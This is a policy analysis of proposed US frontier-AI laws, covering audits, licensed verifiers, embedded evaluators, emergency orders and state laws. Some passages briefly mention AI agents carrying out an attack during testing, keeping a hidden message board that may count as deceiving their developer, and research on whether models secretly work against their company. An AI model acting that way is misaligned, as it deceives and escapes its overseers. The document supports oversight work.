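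### Following a framework and having a good one

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor would see unredacted records and describe any significant departures from the framework. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

Suppose a company's framework promises that two employees will review every test of a model's biological weapons capabilities. An auditor who found that one test in ten had only one reviewer would report it, but would have no duty to say that the tests were too easy to reveal anything. A company could therefore write a lax framework, follow it perfectly and pass the audit, and a careless reader might take the result as evidence that its models are safe.

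Only the very largest developers would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the compliance audit to checking that a student answered the essay question. Judging whether the argument is sound takes much more work, and he thinks it makes sense to reserve that kind of review for the companies that pose the most risk. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, but the bill would exempt the lowest tier even from the compliance audit.

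To get a license, a verifier would need adequate methods and independence from the AI industry. It could hire specialists for parts of the work but would remain responsible for all of it. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception is sensible because it gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

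### The assessment cycle

The verifier would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. Each report would start a series of deadlines:

| Latest day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes |
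| 21 | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The developer reports to the Under Secretary, including that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

Officials would therefore see the verifier's findings as soon as the company did, which would make it harder for the company to bargain over them. If a later discovery showed that a favorable finding was wrong, the verifier would have seven days to say so, and a similar exchange would finish within three weeks. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

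The public would learn less. The developer must publish the assessment but not the verifier's opinion of the developer's response, so readers could learn that a safeguard was weak but not whether the verifier thought the planned repair was good enough. Documents sent to the government are exempt from freedom of information requests. An official who suspected that a company had redacted too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

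The cycle would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the first license was issued that October, the first assessment might not arrive until spring 2029.

### When the verifier finds a problem

A more serious weakness is that the bill doesn't clearly require a developer to fix the problems its verifier finds. The developer can be fined for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its plans. But a company that answered on time, honestly described an inadequate plan and received an unfavorable opinion would not have broken any of those rules. The company would face larger fines for breaking a strict framework than for following one its verifier considered dangerous.

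Bullock made a similar criticism of the June draft, and the July text only partly addresses it. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might let them require repairs, but Bullock warned that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into such language. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said more generally that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

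Congress could fix this by requiring the developer, by a set deadline, to make each recommended repair or show the Under Secretary that another measure would work just as well. That requirement would make the assessment more like a safety standard, which may be why the sponsors left it out.

The bill also gives licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those who died, could sue only for willful misconduct and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules couldn't be found to have committed willful misconduct. People who lost only property couldn't sue the verifier at all, even if it had acted in bad faith.

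Some protection is reasonable, because no verifier could pay for a catastrophe and few firms would enter the business if they could be held liable for one. But instead of full immunity, the bill could cap a verifier's liability at, say, several years of fees, which would still give it a financial reason to be careful. A verifier with immunity mainly risks losing its license. That threat may be weak if only two or three firms are licensed, because the government would be reluctant to put one of them out of business.

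### Auditors who depend on their customers

The developer would choose its verifier and its compliance auditor. The bill bars a compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result, but it can still hire someone else the following year. King argues that competition will reward good work because no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. That is true, but a developer may not want a strict one either. The top tier has only about five companies, so a verifier that lost one customer could lose a fifth of its market.

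The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

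Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding better auditors.

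The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. AI audits are also harder to check than smoke measurements, which a second team can repeat, because honest experts can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The result therefore applies most directly to the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the company ran a test and what score the model got.

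Credit ratings require more judgment, and who pays for them matters too. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. At first, Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings. When Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

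Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company's own staff for safety checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without clearly telling the FAA officials who needed to know. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did the FAA's work, 39% said they perceived undue pressure.

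American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes, so delegation didn't make flying dangerous in general. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also be separate firms rather than employees of the developer. But they could have the same difficulty if a developer didn't tell them about an important late change, and an Under Secretary who relied on their reports could lose the ability to notice the omission. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who does its work and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

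### Ways to make auditors more independent

| Remedy | What it improves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Keeps out incompetent or dishonest firms | The developer still chooses among the licensed ones |
| Random assignment | The developer can't pick a lenient auditor | There may be few qualified firms, with different skills |
| Central payment | The auditor's fee doesn't come from the company it judges | Someone has to set the fee and collect the money |
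| Government evaluators | They don't need to win customers | Government has to hire scarce experts and protect them from political pressure |
| Embedded evaluators | They see problems during development | They may grow close to the staff and depend on the company for access |

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing verifiers, but developers would still choose and pay them. The Gujarat results suggest also assigning verifiers at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work. Assignments could last three years, to give verifiers time to learn a company's systems and spare companies from revealing their secrets to a new firm every year.

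Central payment would be fairly easy to set up, because the bill already charges large developers a fee to fund a public register of their names and owners. A levy of $100 million a year would cover verification for the five largest companies if each needed $20 million. For the repeat checks, the Under Secretary could use the power to order extra assessments "to reproduce or validate" findings.

Random assignment may be harder to get through Congress. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a government-supervised board assign credit rating agencies to some complex securities. The final law mostly replaced the proposal with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

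Government evaluators could do all the verification themselves or check a sample of the private verifiers' work. Checking a sample needs fewer people and fits King's view that CAISI should develop shared testing methods without becoming the regulator. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role or money.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company's monitoring covers every system or how its staff respond to a warning. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument,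 but its point about timing is correct.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason to use them: a company can't publish everything relevant to safety. An evaluator who has seen the secret evidence can tell the public which conclusions it supports. That could make a heavily redacted report much more useful.

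In October, six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, began working with Anthropic on these terms. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators with the lowest tier of access need Anthropic's permission to publish anything.

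OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, including METR and Apollo. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

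Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are also a problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's arrangement clearly conflicts with an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

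Independence can be in doubt even without such business ties. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

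Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the publishing terms, which answer part of the objection. METR can embarrass the company, and ending the arrangement after a bad report would look terrible. The lack of legal authority is still the strongest criticism, though a statute could fix it. Amodei includes embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access on request but would not base them there permanently.

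Legal authority wouldn't stop evaluators from deferring to the companies they evaluate. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would having someone who works off-site review their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests having developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. Evaluators would find it harder to soften their findings out of politeness if they had to say publicly whether a specific claim was true.

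### Protecting employees who report dangers

Under the terms of its work at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee who wants a danger to become known may therefore need to go directly to the government.

Employees often find problems that auditors miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, he or she was fired, quit under pressure or had significantly changed duties.

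The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident, but it contains no protection against retaliation. The June draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considered that limit a serious defect because a company could create a grave danger without breaking any law. Running agents in a badly isolated test, for example, may be reckless but legal. Protection for reporting violations would be more useful if the FRONTIER Act passed, because a company that ignored its own framework would then be breaking federal law.

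Bullock prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose security flaws, violations of federal law, or threats to public health or national security, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department first and could sue if it didn't decide within 180 days. LegisTrack lists the remedies as reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make workers give up these rights or take their claims to private arbitration.

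The protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper, which is a reasonable limit when the information could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. But this means the official who receives the warning has to understand it and be willing to act. Obernolte sponsors both the House version of the whistleblower bill and the FRONTIER Act, so combining them should be one of the easier improvements for Congress to make.

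## Testing before release and the power to stop a model

An employee's warning is of little use unless the official who receives it can act on it. Proposals to give officials that power range from voluntary reviews of new models to mandatory licenses for all advanced models.

| Proposal | Who could delay or stop a model | On what finding | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Nobody, unless the developer agrees | None | Up to 30 days |
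| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, but only while it evaluates the model | None | Until CAISI finishes or misses its deadline |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | The National Security Agency | Recommendations the developer has not carried out | 30 days, with a possible 30 more for the review |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
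| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An agency, perhaps only through a court | One of four listed violations | Until the developer corrects the violation |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | An agency | Unacceptable risk, or capability that has outrun safety | No stated limit, plus a 60-to-90-day wait before building a successor |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | None, because release requires approval | Until the regulator approves |

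### Reviews that can't stop a release

Under the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may come considerably later. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

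The White House was cautious about even a voluntary framework. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. The order Trump later signed gave agencies until August 1 to design the framework, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

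A developer that stays out faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that staying out may put it at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), Ropes & Gray calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up classified benchmarks and a government-run review window. If Congress later made reviews compulsory, officials would already have part of the system in place.

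OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on the day Trump signed the order. The law would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the skill and capacity to evaluate them. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the model. The developer would have to publish what CAISI found and how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

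In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan calls the deadline rule "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. That seems better for a small agency, which would otherwise approve models by default whenever it was busiest. Developers could still reasonably ask for a final date after which they may go ahead.

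An evaluation could have some effect even if the evaluator can't block a release. A developer that released a model after CAISI had warned in writing about a specific danger would be in a weak position if a victim sued for negligence. But Khan points out that liability doesn't undo a biological attack.

### An emergency order, day by day

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model, cover only certain users or purposes, or last only until the developer added a particular safeguard.

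The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. If both sides then used all the time the bill allows for the hearing, and the Secretary issued a final order on the day of the decision, events would run like this:

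| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide; the final order replaces the provisional one |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order |
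| 130 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |
| 220 | The first renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews the order again |

A developer that wanted a faster answer could request the hearing on the first day. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if that comes before day 45, so a decision on day 20 would give the Secretary until day 27 to issue a final order.

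At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" and hand over all the information behind the order. Anthropic got much less information in June, when the letter restricting its models gave no specific details. But the Secretary, or an official the Secretary chose, would also decide the case.

To issue a final order, the Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in a written finding. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the risk, the finding would also have to include a technical assessment that used them. This creates an odd incentive not to publish any methods, because the Secretary would then never have to prepare the assessment.

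Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, it seems that no court could ever review it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for criticizing the government might not fit the exception, since it would be objecting to one order and not to the law. A Secretary could therefore delay a launch for six weeks for a bad reason and never have to defend the decision to a judge, although the bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts.

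After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn an order that was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but judges applying this standard usually defer to officials on technical predictions. The developer could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

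Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A model that earned $1 billion a month would bring in about $33 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop a determined company. The criminal penalty probably would, because anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for that reason by another route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This partly answers the worry that a new law would leave officials free to fall back on export controls. But an official who gave a different reason, such as that foreigners shouldn't have access to the model, might still be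 able to use the older powers. Congress could mostly close this gap by applying the clause to any order that restricts a model because of what it can do.

### Unsafe, but not yet an emergency

Suppose a verifier concludes that a model's weak safeguards leave a 2% chance each year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Nobody knows of any plot. The verifier would report that the safeguards were inadequate, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk was imminent.

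The bill doesn't make clear whether this risk would count as an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines that term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, these definitions require only that the risk exist now, even if the disaster might be years away. The Secretary could then stop the model in the example, and perhaps many others that hardly anyone wants to stop. But under the bill, verifiers must refer a failure to the Secretary when it occurs "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", which implies that some failures don't pose one. A court would probably require something more urgent than a weak safeguard.

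Drug law offers a precedent for the broader reading. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, and appears to have done so only once, in 1977, with the diabetes drug phenformin. Doctors who sued argued that the law required a crisis, and a federal judge disagreed. That ruling would help a Secretary who wanted to act early. But a single use in more than 60 years suggests that officials are reluctant to declare an emergency even when the law lets them.

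The Federal Aviation Administration's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the harm that reluctance can do. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year life, or one every three years. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came in March 2019, about three months after that estimate, and the FAA grounded the plane three days later.

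Outside an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the government order another assessment or seek fines for withheld records, but it wouldn't clearly let officials require repairs. A court could order the developer to follow its own safety framework, including any promise to halt at that level of risk. This gives developers a good reason not to make such a promise.

The bill also forbids large developers to develop or deploy frontier models without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This looks a little like a license, but the Under Secretary has no stated power to reject a complete statement, and the penalty for not filing one is only $10,000 a day.

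Congress could fill the gap with an intermediate power. If a verifier found a model's safeguards inadequate and the developer missed a deadline to fix them, the Under Secretary could limit the model to its existing users or to less dangerous uses. This power would be harder for an official with a grudge to abuse, because someone outside government would first have to judge the safeguards inadequate.

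### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let an agency act if a developer had not completed and published its required reports and evaluations, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer or evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

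The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The threat of a blocked release would give developers a much stronger incentive to complete evaluations than a fine would.

Anthropic suggests several limits on this power and leaves lawmakers to choose among them. One option is to make the agency ask a court for each remedy. In an emergency the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer would have to go to court to get a final order overturned.

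Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If its scientists found a danger that the outside evaluator had missed, they could block the model only if they also showed that the evaluator was unqualified or had lacked time or access. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but it would rely heavily on the evaluator's skill. Having a government agency do the evaluation itself, as Anthropic would ideally like it to be able to do, would end the reliance on an outside evaluator but also remove most of the protection for developers.

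Amodei's five principles of November 30 go further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. National security is much vaguer than the other categories, so it would give officials more room to find a reason to block a model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants regulators to follow a clear procedure. That would help only if lawmakers also defined what counts as a threat.

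An agency such as CAISI would also set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but has not proposed any thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that his plan is still more detailed than those of several other large AI companies. The blogger thezvi supports required testing but doubts the requirement will be strong enough, because the major developers already test their models, with help from outsiders. Required tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

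### A speed limit on building successors

Amodei would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The delay would give researchers more time to test the model and improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). An agency could extend the delay, and safety work would be exempt. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no humans involved.

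The rule would limit how fast that process could run. If each model built the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, however quickly the models worked, and a 90-day wait would allow about four. The rule would slow development much less while humans still did most of the research. A developer that took a year to produce a new model could lose at most about a quarter of that year to a 90-day wait, and less in practice, because it could keep working with its older models. If AI cut the work to a month, the same wait would be three times as long as the work.

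Enforcing the wait would be difficult. A developer could make a series of small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, and the two sometimes overlap, as when a model fixes a bug in the training software. Tech Trenches points out that in Anthropic's voluntary 14-day trial, the company itself decides where ordinary research ends and safety work begins. A legally required wait would need outside evaluators who could read the logs of the model's work, and a rule that counted small improvements together.

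### Approval before release or intervention afterwards

Amodei wants government to regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates airplanes and drugs. The FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both approve products before companies can sell them, and both can be slow. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, even though the plane was a new version of an old design. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, after a 60-day check of the application. Amodei says a drug takes 7 to 8 years to get through the whole regulatory system.

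A frontier model couldn't wait as long as a new drug does. Even a one-year review would probably last longer than the American lead over China, and the model might be obsolete by the end. But much of the time spent testing drugs goes into watching patients, whereas a model can answer thousands of test questions in a day. People need longer to look for ways around the safeguards and decide what the results mean. A review of 30 to 60 days is plausible if testers get access early, though it won't reveal problems that appear only after months of use.

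Tight deadlines can also lead to worse decisions. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to fund FDA reviewers, and the agency has accepted deadlines in return. Over the next decade, the average approval time for new drugs fell from about two years to a little over one. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data, and the study can't prove that haste was the cause. The finding is still a reason to give a late AI evaluator more time, as Khan suggests, so it doesn't have to choose between a rushed review and none at all.

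A power to stop models after release avoids delaying safe ones. Suppose a regulator would have to review 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and each review would take 30 days. Requiring approval before release would delay the 19 safe models by a combined 570 days. With only a power to intervene after release, the safe models would come out immediately, but the dangerous one would stay in use until someone noticed a problem and persuaded an official to act.

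The two approaches also put the burden of proof on different people. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act requires a developer to convince officials that its model is safe enough, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires officials to show that the model is dangerous. When test results are unclear, as they often are, the model would stay off the market under licensing but remain on it under the emergency power.

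Which mistake is worse depends largely on whether the release can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall published weights. Congress could therefore require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model, and rely more on later intervention for models that stay on company servers. Prior approval would still make sense for some of those models, especially if tests could not rule out that a model would seriously help someone build biological weapons, because one user could do irreversible harm before the company noticed.

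### Whether release is still the right checkpoint

The June order's review and OpenAI's proposed evaluation both come just before release, too late to have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's blueprint would add periodic outside assessments covering powerful models in internal use, but CAISI would use the results to inform policymakers and couldn't stop a model based on them.

Congress could require approval before internal use, but it would have trouble defining when internal use begins. Developers test unfinished versions of a model throughout training. They also have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so the law would have to allow testing before approval. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so a law with that exception could have missed it too. Tests of dangerous abilities need their own rules, such as a requirement to prove that the test environment is cut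 off from the internet.

Amodei would require a risk assessment when a developer starts training a new frontier model and another when it starts using the model internally. The first can't reveal much about abilities the model doesn't yet have, but it can check whether thieves could steal the weights and whether the company's monitoring works. The second could determine how much access the model gets to the company's systems. After that, officials would need current information more than another approval. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers internal use, but the Secretary can act only on what the department knows, and the developer's regular summaries might arrive three months apart.

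These smaller checks would probably do more than a single approval just before release. A developer would have to show only what it could reasonably know at each stage, and officials could intervene before the model helped build its successor.

### Whether CAISI could do the work

CAISI would evaluate models under OpenAI's blueprint and might set the capability thresholds under Amodei's plan. In fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed the institute that became CAISI up to $10 million. Khan estimates that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft implies funding of about $100 million a year. Computing power would take a fairly small part of that money, because testing a model requires far less computing than training one. Khan expects the shortage of experts and the cost of secure systems for classified work to be harder problems.

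The number of experts need not be enormous. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each submit six models a year, and each review takes eight people a month. That is 240 person-months of work a year, or 20 full-time staff. But if all five developers submitted a model in the same month, CAISI would need 40 people to finish on time. It would need more to follow what happened inside the companies between releases.

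Hiring 40 specialists at $1 million each would cost $40 million a year, which would fit within $100 million, but each salary would be far above normal federal pay. OpenAI's blueprint recommends special hiring rules like those Congress created for its semiconductor program. Khan warns that such rules speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap with industry. Many recruits would also come from the companies they had to evaluate, so CAISI would need conflict-of-interest rules.

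Khan also worries that CAISI would have to take on too much at once. It would be testing models, writing standards, certifying private assessors and working out how to measure recursive self-improvement, and all of this work would need the same few experts. Tests for biological weapons would also require other agencies to share classified information with CAISI's staff.

CAISI could start with hacking, where it has already tested several models, and Congress could introduce blocking powers in the same sequence. An official could defend a blocking order in court much more easily with hacking test results than with a measure of self-improvement that nobody has yet agreed on.

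## State and European laws already in force, and federal preemption

Congress can build on existing laws. California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will start on January 1, 2027. The state laws mostly require disclosure. European officials can also order a company to withdraw a model, but they have had that power only since August 2026.

### Three similar state laws

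California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and give employees a way to raise concerns. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these rules, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

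New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same structure. Comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS show that the three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
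| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Required for large developers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regular filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

Outside audits were the hardest requirement to pass. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025, but both states dropped the requirement before the bills became law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

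The state laws also define incidents narrowly. In California, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it might apply to the agents' hidden message board. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report the attack to California. The FRONTIER Act's definition is better because it covers any loss of control.

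### California's first year

The clearest effect of SB 53 is that large developers must now publish frameworks they used to publish by choice. These frameworks vary widely in quality. xAI's is the standard example of a thin one, and Bullock contrasts it with Elon Musk's frequent warnings that superintelligence could end humanity. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its own safety policy, so even a long framework may not be the one a company uses to make decisions.

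SB 53 has at least made vague promises riskier to break, because a company that breaks one now risks a fine as well as its reputation. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model rated high for hacking ability, without some safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods, *Fortune* reported at the time. OpenAI's defense shows how much a company can gain from ambiguous wording.

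No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public. California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. But the first page of the Attorney General's November complaint against OpenAI doesn't cite SB 53. The state based this case, its biggest against a frontier developer, on two much older laws, even though SB 53 was written for such developers. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may be part of the reason.

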